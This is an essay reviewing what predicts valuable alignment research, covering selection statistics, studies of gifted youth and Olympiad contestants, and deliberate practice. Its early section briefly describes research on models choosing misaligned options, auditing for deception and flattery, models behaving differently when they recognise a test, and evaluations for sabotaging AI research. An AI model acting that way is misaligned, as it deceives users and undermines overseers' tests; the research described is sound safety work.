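# What Predicts Valuable Contributions to Alignment Research

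## What is being predicted, and how prediction is measured

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. AI companies, government institutes, universities and charities hire people to do it, and several fellowships train newcomers. All of them have to choose among applicants years before anyone can see what those applicants will achieve, and they disagree about whether to look for exceptional ability, training in the field, a good mentor or a certain temperament. Some doubt that anything predicts much, because chance has such a large effect on a research career. Judging between these views is hard without first deciding what counts as a valuable contribution and what makes one forecast better than another.

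### What alignment researchers do

*Alignment*, the web page of the Anthropic team that does alignment research on Claude models, divides the job between training models to be helpful, honest and harmless and testing and overseeing them. Across the wider field, daily work varies at least as much by method. Some people prove theorems, some run experiments on models, and some build software for other researchers.

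AI debate is an example of the theoretical kind. Two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges only a small piece of the dispute, because powerful systems produce work that no human can check in full. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules under which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the paper's example, a debater called Alice claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and marks two-thirds of them as supporting it. If her claim is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so she has falsely marked at least one-sixth of them. Her opponent, Bob, checks a random paper from those she marked. He has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a false mark, and ten such checks would expose Alice about 94% of the time. If Alice instead marks only 50 papers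 out of 99, a single false mark changes the verdict, and random checks will probably miss it. The rules therefore let Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses. This is a theorem about idealised debaters and an idealised judge, and it does not establish whether the rules will help train a real system.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested experimentally whether a language model behaves worse because its training text is full of stories about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, changing only the text about AI, and then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents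 in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The scenarios measure which of two written answers a fairly small model picks, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a large model does when it acts.

Petri, a free set of alignment tests that Anthropic released in October 2025, is an example of research engineering. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and similar faults. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The third version separates the auditor from the model under test, so users can adjust each separately. An add-on makes the situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave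 differently.

Someone who could prove the debate theorem might be little help in building Petri, and vice versa. This is a reason to doubt that one predictor will work for the whole field.

Much of the direct evidence about selection in this field comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with roughly 100 experienced mentors. Its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks. MATS paid the fellows' living and computing costs, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere supervised them.

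### The candidate predictors

A predictor is something known about a person beforehand, such as a test score, that a selector uses to forecast later work. Four kinds dominate the argument:

- **Ability** means general reasoning power, as tests and competitions try to capture it.
- **Training** covers degrees, courses and earlier research, whether in machine learning or in alignment itself.
- **Mentors** stands for whoever supervises a newcomer, along with the colleagues and institution around them.
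- **Temperament** takes in persistence, curiosity and how much someone cares about the problem.

People who stress chance can accept that each of these helps. They claim that luck in topics, timing and collaborators far outweighs the rest, so a selector can do little better than admit competent people and wait.

Selectors also often talk about research taste. *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Arnold and patrickdward, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. More exactly, it is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Taste affects the choice of project as well as smaller decisions, such as which odd result to chase and when to give up on an idea. People variously attribute good taste to talent, years of practice, or having watched a good supervisor make decisions, so saying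 that taste matters does not settle the original disagreement.

### What counts as a valuable contribution

Researchers test a predictor by comparing it with an outcome measure, a later result that stands in for valuable work. The MATS website reports the usual measures. Of the programme's alumni from before 2026, 75% now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS also reports more than 215 publications over four years, more than 17,000 citations, and an h-index of 59, which means that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each. These figures don't measure how much safer any AI system has become.

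Many studies use citations because they are easy to count and available for almost every field. *Gender imbalances among top-cited scientists across scientific disciplines over time*, a study of nearly 5.8 million authors, points to evidence that scientists misuse and game them, and adds that differences in citation counts may partly reflect how many papers each person publishes. Citations also count the same whether the citing paper attacks the work or builds on it. They can miss the use of software, since a government institute that runs Petri on a new model benefits from the tool even if it never cites it. Publication counts can miss work done inside companies, which may never be published. Prizes reflect more careful judgement, but they come late and go to very few people, so a study that relies on them provides little information about everyone else.

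Employment is easier to observe and comes sooner, but it reflects an employer's judgment of the candidate, which may have been based on the predictor being studied. If laboratories hire based on coding tests, coding scores will predict employment even if they are unrelated to research quality. Surveys of former fellows are also biased because people choose whether to reply. MATS warns that the 123 respondents to its 2025 alumni survey are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

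A mentor's rating comes from someone who watched the work, but it covers only a few weeks. MATS (2026) analyzed its own selection records and found that mentors' scores for separate qualities mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression (a halo effect).

A worse problem behind all of these is that the value of safety work can stay unsettled for years. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network that seemed to spread its detection of cars across neurons that detect dogs. The finding helped persuade much of the field of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers must untangle a network before they can study it, and many began building tools to do that. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are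 Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence, and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and it may turn out to be wrong.

Cammarata has become more hopeful about reading networks directly, while two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain them completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear more directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Someone who set out in 2019 to predict who would do valuable interpretability research would still not know in 2026 exactly whom to count as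 a success.

### A few people produce much of the most cited work

Citations, though an imperfect measure, are clearly concentrated among a small share of scientists. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, collected Google Scholar citations for scientists at eight leading universities. At Princeton, the most-cited tenth of scientists hold 69% of the citations and the least-cited half hold under 3%. At the Technion, where the top tenth's share is the smallest of the eight, the figures are 53% and 7%. The data exclude anyone with fewer than 500 citations, so students do not cause the gap. Some of the gap must still come from combining disciplines with different citation habits and researchers of different ages.

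For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by a careers charity, estimates that the top tenth of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of the output. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026) describes considerable differences even within the most-cited 2% of scientists, and cites earlier work showing that citation inequality has grown over time. Citations are also unequal within a single career. For the 15 Nobel laureates whom Frahm and Shepelyansky examined, a tenth of each laureate's articles drew on average 71% of the citations. Most papers by a great scientist attract little notice, so any one early paper is a weak basis for a forecast.

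Selection matters more when a few people produce most of the value. Suppose ten applicants would produce 100 units of value in total, and one of them would produce 65. A programme that admits only the other nine loses about two-thirds of the value, even if all nine were worth admitting. On this reasoning, finding the exceptional applicant is worth a great deal of effort.

The argument holds only if someone can recognise that applicant in advance. As 80,000 Hours points out, a lottery also has a few huge winners, even though every ticket had the same chance. Citations can be skewed even if ability is not, because scientists tend to cite papers that are already well known. Skill can also produce skew when several abilities multiply. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of choosing problems, running experiments and writing up results would produce about 3.4 times as much.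 Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) started from the same difficulty in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, which compares fighter pilots, Olympic athletes and scientists competing for grants. They note that very unequal success is common, but that it is often unclear whether it reflects accumulated skill or a runaway advantage.

### How to read the statistics

Studies of prediction report their results in several ways, and the same result can look weak in one and strong in another. To illustrate, an imaginary programme gives a test to all 1,000 of its applicants, and years later a panel decides which of them have done valuable work.

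| | Valuable work | No valuable work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Failed the test | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is how common an outcome is in the whole group. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. For the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, a base rate of 5.5%. The share of correct forecasts is a poor guide when success is rare. A forecaster who predicted rejection for every MATS applicant would have been right about 95% of the time but would have identified none of the people who received offers.

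A **correlation** describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. A predictor's **validity** is its correlation with an outcome measure. If the validity is 0.3 and both quantities follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people in the top half on the predictor will also be in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50% if the predictor were worthless.

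**Variance explained (R²)** is the share of the differences in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for, from 0 to 1. For one predictor, it is the square of the correlation with the outcome, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%. Shares from different predictors cannot always be added, because predictors may carry some of the same information. If two predictors each explain 9% and correlate with each other at 0.5, together they explain 12% rather than 18%.

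**AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen non-success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two people who succeeded scored 80 and 60, and three who did not succeed scored 70, 50 and 40. Pairing each successful person with each unsuccessful one gives six pairs. The successful person has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

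**Odds ratio.** The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who do not. Among those who passed the imaginary test, the odds are 40 to 160, or 0.25. Among those who failed, they are 60 to 740, or about 0.08. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.1. People who pass are 2.7 times as likely to succeed (20% against 7.5%), but readers often mistake the odds ratio for this figure.

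The table as a whole gives a correlation of 0.17, which explains about 3% of the variance, and an AUC of 0.61. It is accurate to call the test weak, because it explains so little of the variance. It is also accurate to call it useful, because people who pass have about three times the odds of doing valuable work as those who fail, and admitting only those who pass doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Still, most of those who pass never do valuable work, and 60 of the 100 who do valuable work failed the test.

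The share of passing applicants who succeed also depends on how strictly success is defined. Suppose the panel counts only 10 of the 1,000 applicants as successes, and the test is exactly as good as before at telling successes from the rest. The AUC and the odds ratio stay the same, but only about 2% of those who pass are successes. A test that is useful for finding competent researchers may therefore help very little in finding the rare outstanding one.

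### Predictors and causes

None of these numbers shows why a predictor works. Suppose people who attend an alignment reading group later do better research. The group may have taught them something, or it may have attracted keen people who would have done well anyway. An employer choosing between two candidates can treat attendance as a useful sign either way, but a charity deciding whether to fund more reading groups needs to know which explanation is right, because in the second case more groups wouldn't improve anyone's research.

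A cause can also fail to show up as a predictor. If every applicant to a programme codes well, coding skill cannot predict which of them will do good research, even if the work depends on it. Studying only people who were selected can weaken a real correlation (range restriction) or produce a false one (collider bias).

The distinction matters even to the employer once candidates learn what the employer looks for. If attending the reading group was only ever a sign of keenness, it soon stops being one when ambitious applicants start to attend because it looks good on a form.

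## The case for exceptional cognitive ability

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI believe alignment is so hard that only a few people alive today could advance it. If they are right, training a thousand competent researchers may achieve less than finding one exceptional person and persuading them to switch to alignment. Their usual examples of such ability are John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, and Terence Tao, who won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a boy and later the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

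### Why alignment might need exceptional minds

*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for exceptional cognitive ability in what it calls hard worlds, where a solution has to be very robust. The easiest way to reach such a solution is probably to find a new way of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. That would be closer to a scientific revolution than to another experiment on an existing model. The writer therefore asks whether a 20-year-old Tao, motivated and well mentored, could become a "super-Einstein for alignment research", and has two real people in mind, both 22 or younger.

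This argument depends on the world being hard in that sense. Building a test suite like Petri takes skill, but many capable people could probably do it. If most useful safety work is like that, finding another von Neumann is much less urgent.

Not everyone who thinks the problem is this hard wants to recruit famous mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic writers, argued that offering $5 million each to "legible geniuses", people whose achievements in other subjects already show their talent, would not produce great alignment work. His main reason is that alignment lacks quick feedback. A mathematician usually finds out fairly soon whether a proof works, and colleagues can agree on who is good. In alignment, a mistaken idea can look promising for years, so someone who has always worked with quick feedback may be unable to do equally good work without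 it. Yudkowsky adds that these people chose fields where others could easily see their brilliance, which may not be where humanity most needed it. He also thinks the right mix of abilities is so rare that any given genius probably lacks it.

The LessWrong question suggests that the missing ability is "consistency of world model", the ability to build deep models over long periods and notice tiny contradictions in them. It distinguishes this from what IQ tests measure, such as working memory and fast pattern recognition. Very roughly, IQ helps a person generate ideas, and a consistent world model helps them reject the bad ones. The writer puts von Neumann and Tao near the human limit for IQ and Einstein near the limit for consistency, and thinks that alignment is mainly short of people who can tell real progress from work that only looks like it. Training might improve that ability, especially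 in people whose IQ is already very high. One commenter replied that this kind of wisdom may have more to do with personality, or may be an acquired skill.

Nobody has measured any of this, and there is no test for consistency of world model, so where Tao would score on one is a guess. The guess matters for selection because, if it is right, a programme that recruits from olympiads and top test scores will find people with plenty of ideas but too few with the scarcer ability, which sounds much like research taste.

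There is far more evidence on whether the ability that tests do measure still makes a difference at the extreme.

### The claim that ability stops mattering

According to an old and popular idea, a scientist has to be clever enough to master the subject, but above some threshold, often set at an IQ of about 120, extra cleverness adds nothing, and persistence, creativity or luck decides who succeeds. If so, an alignment fellowship would waste effort by looking for exceptional ability, since most of its serious applicants are probably above the threshold already.

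Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, call the threshold a myth and blame the design of the studies behind it. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow direct the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed several thousand high-scoring adolescents since the 1970s, so they are defending their own life's work. Their reply is nonetheless specific enough to check. They argue that a study can detect differences among very able people only if it meets four conditions:

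- The test must be hard enough that the ablest people do not all get top marks.
- The sample must be large.
- The study must look at several outcomes, and these must be rare or have no low upper limit.
- Enough years must pass for people to become experts.

If two 13-year-olds answer every question on a school test correctly, their scores cannot predict any later difference between them, even if one had reached her limit and the other could have solved much harder problems. An outcome that nearly everyone achieves hides differences too. If nearly everyone in a gifted group finishes university, a researcher who counts degrees will find no advantage for the most able, even if they go on to make most of the discoveries. The researcher will also miss those discoveries if the study ends when the participants are 23.

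In both cases the graph shows a flat line even though ability still matters, which is how a false threshold could arise. A real threshold would produce the same flat line, so only a study that meets the four conditions can distinguish the two.

### How SMPY separated the top 1%

The psychologist Julian Stanley began SMPY at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. According to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), he and his successors found participants through talent searches. They invited American seventh and eighth graders, aged about 12 or 13, who had scored in the top few percent on standardised tests their schools already gave. The children then took college entrance exams, chiefly the SAT, which students normally take at 17 or 18. Their scores on these exams were spread out much like those of high-school seniors, whereas their scores on the school tests had bunched together at the top.

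According to Lubinski and Benbow, before the SAT's scoring changed in the mid-1990s, a child under 13 who scored 500 out of 800 in mathematics was in the top 1 in 200 for that age, and one who scored 700 was in the top 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of these children would have hit the test's ceiling if they had been tested at 17 or 18 instead. People in the top 1% differ widely in ability. That group covers more than a third of the range of human ability, starting at an IQ of about 135, and a few people score far higher. For people of above-average ability, the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores is an excellent measure of general intelligence.

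Stanley wanted SMPY to nurture bright children as well as study them, and he later set up enrichment programmes for them (Nature, 2016). Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which participants who had moved through school faster later produced more, for instance in scientific publications, than equally able people who had not. So high scorers may owe some of their success to the help their scores brought them. This complicates comparisons with the general population most, because few people outside the talent searches had such help.

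### Differences within the top 1%

SMPY's researchers added the age-13 mathematical and verbal scores of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, and divided the group into quarters by total score. More than 25 years later, they counted achievements that are rare in the general population: a doctorate (under 2% of people), a refereed publication in science or in literature (under 1% for each), a patent (1%) and an income in the top 5%. Using odds ratios, Lubinski and Benbow report that the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to reach these achievements, though even the bottom quarter far exceeded the general population's rates.

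This is direct evidence against the threshold, because everyone in the bottom quarter already had an IQ well above 120. A sceptic could answer that the scores matter only because high scorers get into better universities and stay for doctorates, which then lead to publications.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, tested this answer on 1,586 people in the top 1%. They grouped participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and compared the share in each group who had at least one patent or scientific publication. In every group, people with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have one. This held even though people who earned a doctorate with a lower score probably had some other strength, such as persistence, which should have narrowed the gap between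 high and low scorers with the same degree. According to Lubinski and Benbow, similar results hold after researchers allow for the quality of the university attended. The outcome measure is crude, though, since one minor patent counts as much as a career of discoveries.

An earlier SMPY paper by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) reported on participants from age 13 to 33. It used formulas that combined SAT scores with a questionnaire on the children's values. Researchers had first fitted these formulas to the kind of degree people took (humanities, science and technology, or other), and the formulas still predicted their kind of occupation at 33. This is good evidence that information from age 13 can predict which field people enter. It is weaker evidence about how well they do there, and it doesn't show how much SAT scores predict on their own, because the formulas also include values.

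SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists these papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". The heading is fair if the hypothesis is that ability makes no difference above some level. But many people who talk about a threshold probably mean that other things matter more above that level. The SMPY comparisons don't refute this weaker claim, and Lubinski and Benbow would partly agree with it, since they accept that interests, opportunity and hours of work also shape what gifted people achieve.

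### The top 1 in 10,000

SMPY followed a much smaller group of people who come closest to the von Neumann of the alignment argument. These 320 people scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13, and almost all had estimated IQs of at least 160. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) tested whether the group's record was a fluke by tracing 259 equally able people whom Duke University's Talent Identification Program had found separately. The table shows what share of each group had various achievements by about age 40, as Lubinski and Benbow report them.

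| Achievement | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten programme | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

The replication largely succeeded. Two programmes in different places, SMPY and Duke, tested 12-year-olds and each identified a group in which more than a third later earned doctorates, compared with fewer than 2% of the population. For patents, the comparison was 15% against 1%, an odds ratio of about 17. The SMPY group had more patents and the Duke group had more publications, so neither set of percentages is a precise estimate for people at this level of ability.

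The advantage over people in the top 1% is much smaller, at least for academic careers. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning into their early fifties, and 4.1% had earned tenure at a major research university. The odds of such tenure were about 1.9 times as high for SMPY's top 1 in 10,000, but only about 1.05 times as high for the Duke group. These comparisons are rough because the top 1 in 10,000 were about a decade younger, many of them qualified on verbal rather than mathematical scores, and only about 24 people in the SMPY group and 11 in the Duke group had such tenure. Lubinski and Benbow conclude from the wider record that the top 1 in 10,000 achieve more than the top 1%, which is probably right, though tenure is weak evidence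 for it.

Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues made another comparison in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*. They found that 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a test at age 12 had done about as well by their mid-30s as 586 graduate students from top-ranked American science and engineering programmes. That single test had identified people about as promising as those whom admissions committees chose some ten years later with much more information.

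### Most of them produced nothing exceptional

The same table is also the best evidence against relying on ability alone. In the SMPY group, 56% did not earn a doctorate, 76% had no peer-reviewed publication and 85% held no patent. All of these achievements fall well short of founding a new paradigm, which is the standard in the alignment argument. Fewer people meet higher standards, such as eminence in their careers. Lubinski and Benbow describe a study of 677 precocious adolescents in which researchers judged 12% to have become eminent by age 50.

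Lubinski and Benbow reply that critics assume gifted people share the critics' ambitions for them. Many gifted people preferred shorter hours or other kinds of work. One member of the SMPY group became a deputy assistant to a president of the United States, and one from Duke made more than $100,000 a year at poker. Counts of papers and patents leave out such people, some of whom might have done excellent research if they had wanted to. This is a reasonable point, but it helps an alignment programme only a little, because the programme needs people who will do the research, and a test score is weak evidence of whether they want to.

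The other difficulty is the base rate. Exceptionally able people are so rare that they make up a small share of those who achieve something like a patent, even if each of them is much more likely to do so. Among a million people, about 100 are in the top 1 in 10,000 on any one ability. If 15% of those 100 hold patents, and 1% of the whole million do, then the top group has only 15 of about 10,000 patent holders. A recruiter who looked only at that group would miss more than 99% of them. Nature's feature on SMPY remarks on "how much the precociously gifted outweigh the rest of society in their influence", which may well be true per person but is not true in total for an achievement like a patent. The proportions might be very different for rarer achievements, and the dispute about alignment is partly about how rare the needed achievement is.

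Large totals can also mislead. The 1,650 people in the 2014 follow-up had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, but that averages fewer than five articles each. Most of them probably published fewer than the average, because in most groups a few people publish a great deal.

Some participants may not have done their best work yet. In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (2026) told the participants from the 1970s, now in or near their sixties, that their next follow-up would start in January 2027, roughly 15 years after the last. It should show how much achievements in later life change the findings so far, and whether the early scores still predict those achievements.

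### Which abilities matter

Tests of a single general ability also hide large differences among people at the top. In Lubinski and Benbow's plot of mathematical and verbal scores for the top 1 in 10,000, some people with extraordinary mathematical scores have verbal scores only around the cut-off for the top 1%. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow of 2,409 adults who had been in the top 1% at 13. Those with different patterns of ability had gone on to significantly different careers and creative work. In general, SMPY participants who were stronger verbally leaned towards literature and the humanities, and those stronger mathematically towards science and technology.

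The SAT does not measure spatial ability, the capacity to picture and manipulate shapes. In the late 1970s SMPY gave 563 of its participants spatial tests meant for high-school seniors. By age 48, 160 of the 563 had produced at least one refereed publication or patent. Researchers sorted these 160 into four categories: 27 with publications in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences, 35 in biology or medicine, 65 in other science and technology, and 33 with patents. They tried to predict each person's category from their scores at age 13. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance, and adding the spatial score explained another 7.5%.

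People who had published in the humanities and social sciences tended to have stronger verbal than spatial scores, while people with patents tended to have stronger spatial than verbal scores. People who had published in science and technology tended to score high on all three abilities. That is an impressive result for a few hours of testing 35 years earlier. But the analysis covered only people who had already produced something, so the 18% applies only to the kind of work they did. It doesn't show that spatial ability explains who produces anything, or whose work is best.

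Lubinski and Benbow report that talent searches miss about half of the young people in the top 1% for spatial ability, because the searches test only mathematics and verbal reasoning. An alignment programme that selected only on mathematical tests might miss people in the same way, particularly those who would be good at building things.

These findings partly support the doubt about Tao, because people who match on one or two kinds of exceptional ability go on to do different work depending on the others. But the three abilities in the SMPY studies are all standard ones, and no one has shown that having a consistent world model is an ability separate from IQ that a test could measure.

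### Evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad

Few SMPY participants went on to do the kind of research that the alignment argument is about. A study of young mathematicians is more relevant. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six high-school students, who try to solve six hard problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. Agarwal and Gaulé matched the contestants to records of doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015.

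Agarwal and Gaulé compared Olympiad contestants from the same country and year. Each extra point scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications, 4.5% more citations, and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. The publication and citation differences compound, so a ten-point gap corresponds to roughly 30% more publications and 55% more citations. Among the 1,023 contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, higher scorers still published more and were cited more, even when compared with people from the same Olympiad and graduate school. A threshold above which extra ability stops mattering would be hard to reconcile with these results, because all of these people had already been among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

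The scores explain only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, a correlation of about 0.28. This is quite strong given that the contest was held years earlier and that national teams had already selected the contestants for talent, which weakens correlations by narrowing the range of ability (range restriction).

The gap is wider at the very top. Agarwal and Gaulé calculate that a gold medallist who earned a mathematics doctorate was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, 14 went to former Olympiad medallists, 12 of whom had won gold. The figure of 50 is based on a handful of winners and could easily have been 30 or 80, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Ability therefore seems to matter more for the greatest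 achievements than for ordinary output, as people who want a Tao for alignment would expect. Still, only about 0.2% of the contestants won a Fields Medal, and 12 of the 26 medals went to people who had never won an Olympiad medal.

Winning a medal doesn't seem to explain much of the high scorers' later success. A medal could help by strengthening an application or giving a teenager the confidence to become a mathematician. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for instance, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver, although their performances were practically the same. Across the years, people just above a cut-off did no better later than people just below it. The estimates are imprecise, so a small effect is possible. But higher scorers also tended to do better among people with the same colour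 of medal, which the medal can't explain.

The near-miss comparison cannot separate inborn ability from practice. Agarwal and Gaulé use "talent" to mean the problem-solving capacity that a person shows as a teenager, whatever its source, and national teams train hard for the contest. A selector can use the score either way, but anyone who hopes to produce more such people would want to know how much of it comes from coaching.

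The Olympiad is also an unusually favourable case for the ability view, because the contest and the later research are both mathematics. But Agarwal and Gaulé point out that research also involves forming concepts and choosing hypotheses. Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution, and they have only a few hours to find it, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about quick feedback. The scores predicted mathematical research despite these differences, which counts somewhat against him, but mathematicians can still check one another's finished proofs.

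In the study, the strongest limit on what talented people produced was where they were born. In the 2020 version of Agarwal and Gaulé's *Invisible Geniuses*, contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. The 2018 version traces much of the gap to an early stage, the mathematics doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn one, about the same effect as scoring 15 fewer points. Among those who did earn one, the remaining gap was small and uncertain.

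Agarwal and Gaulé checked whether medallists from poorer countries had gone into other careers instead of mathematics. As a group, they were no more likely than medallists from richer countries to hold academic jobs in other subjects or prominent jobs in industry, and those from the poorest countries were more likely to have no trace online. Some may have done valuable work that the study did not detect. The gap in doctorates was entirely in degrees taken in the home country, and it was smaller where that country had a strong mathematics department, so a lack of places to train is probably part of the reason.

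This finding may be the most useful one for someone who believes that alignment needs exceptionally able people. Terence Tao already has a career, and laboratories and universities compete for recent gold medallists at famous departments. A contestant with the same score in a country with no strong mathematics department may have few offers, and recruiters can find such contestants because the Olympiad publishes every participant's name and score.

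## The case for training in the field

People who think training matters most argue that original work needs a large stock of knowledge and practised skill, which takes years to build, so what someone has already learned should predict their contribution better than how clever they are. They would expect Olympiad contestants from poor countries, who were less likely to do a doctorate, to publish less than equally high scorers from rich countries. If they are right, an alignment fellowship choosing between a brilliant newcomer to machine learning and a less brilliant applicant with three years' experience in it should usually choose the second.

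### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson developed the best-known theory behind this view. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes an early experiment in which a college student practised memorising strings of random digits. He could recall seven digits at first, which is typical, and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

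Ericsson then looked for equally effective training outside the laboratory. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violinists at a leading music academy. The best students estimated that they had practised alone for more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 hours for the good students and 4,600 for the least accomplished. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that practice could largely explain differences in performance, without rare inborn talent.

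Only some practice counts as deliberate practice, which Ericsson and Harwell (2019) define in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. It requires an expert teacher who picks something each pupil can improve before the next lesson. The pupil must understand the goal, get immediate feedback on each attempt, and keep adjusting until the attempts come close to the goal. A violinist, for example, can hear that a phrase is out of tune and play it again.

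Ericsson calls merely doing a job "naïve practice", and he doesn't expect it to improve anyone much. In one study, older professional pianists had practised alone for about 58,000 hours on average and young experts for about 18,000, yet the older group played no better, though age may have reduced their skill. Still, a selector who accepts the theory should care more about what applicants did during their years of experience than about how many years they have.

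### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the theory by pooling 88 studies with about 11,000 participants. According to their later correction, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

The last two figures are weak evidence about research, although they seem to count heavily against training. The figure for professions comes from seven results covering 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, but no scientists. The education studies mostly compared university students' hours of study with their grades.

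Two other patterns are a bigger problem for the theory. In the original 2014 figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. If research belongs with the unpredictable activities, hours of practice may explain little there too. Practice also explained 20% of the variance when interviewers asked people to recall their hours, but only 5% when people logged their hours as they went, which is probably more accurate.

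Macnamara later repeated the violin study. According to *Researchers suggest amount of practice is not what differentiates great musicians* (2019), the less accomplished players had averaged about 6,000 hours of practice by age 20, while the good and the best players had both averaged about 11,000.

Ericsson and Harwell object that most of the 88 studies didn't measure deliberate practice. Some counted hours spent in lectures, and one included the time athletes spent watching their sport on television. In the studies that Ericsson and Harwell accept, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. Much of that increase comes from their assumption that people's estimates of past practice have a reliability of only 0.6 (1 would mean no error), since dividing 29% by 0.6 gives 48%. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of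 the 88 studies, including several he had once cited in support of his own theory.

Neither side of this dispute has a good estimate for research, so it matters less for alignment than it might seem. Ericsson and Harwell exclude the education studies, the closest to research training, partly because too little is known about hours of study to say what kind of practice they are. *Does Practice Enhance Adaptability?* notes that earlier work had neglected deliberate practice in science.

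Ericsson's conditions also fit only parts of the job. A newcomer can practise writing code that trains a model, because many mistakes show up quickly. Choosing a research question doesn't meet the conditions, because a teacher can't set it as an exercise and mark it by the next lesson.

### Why training can matter without predicting much

Even a perfect study might find that training predicts little about which researchers do better, although all of them depend on it. Hambrick and colleagues distinguish how much training improves each person from whether people with more training outperform people with less. The digit experiment addresses the first question, but the second can have a different answer because people learn at such different speeds. In one study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players took from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours to reach master level. If slow learners practise until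 they catch up, hours of practice may not predict skill at all.

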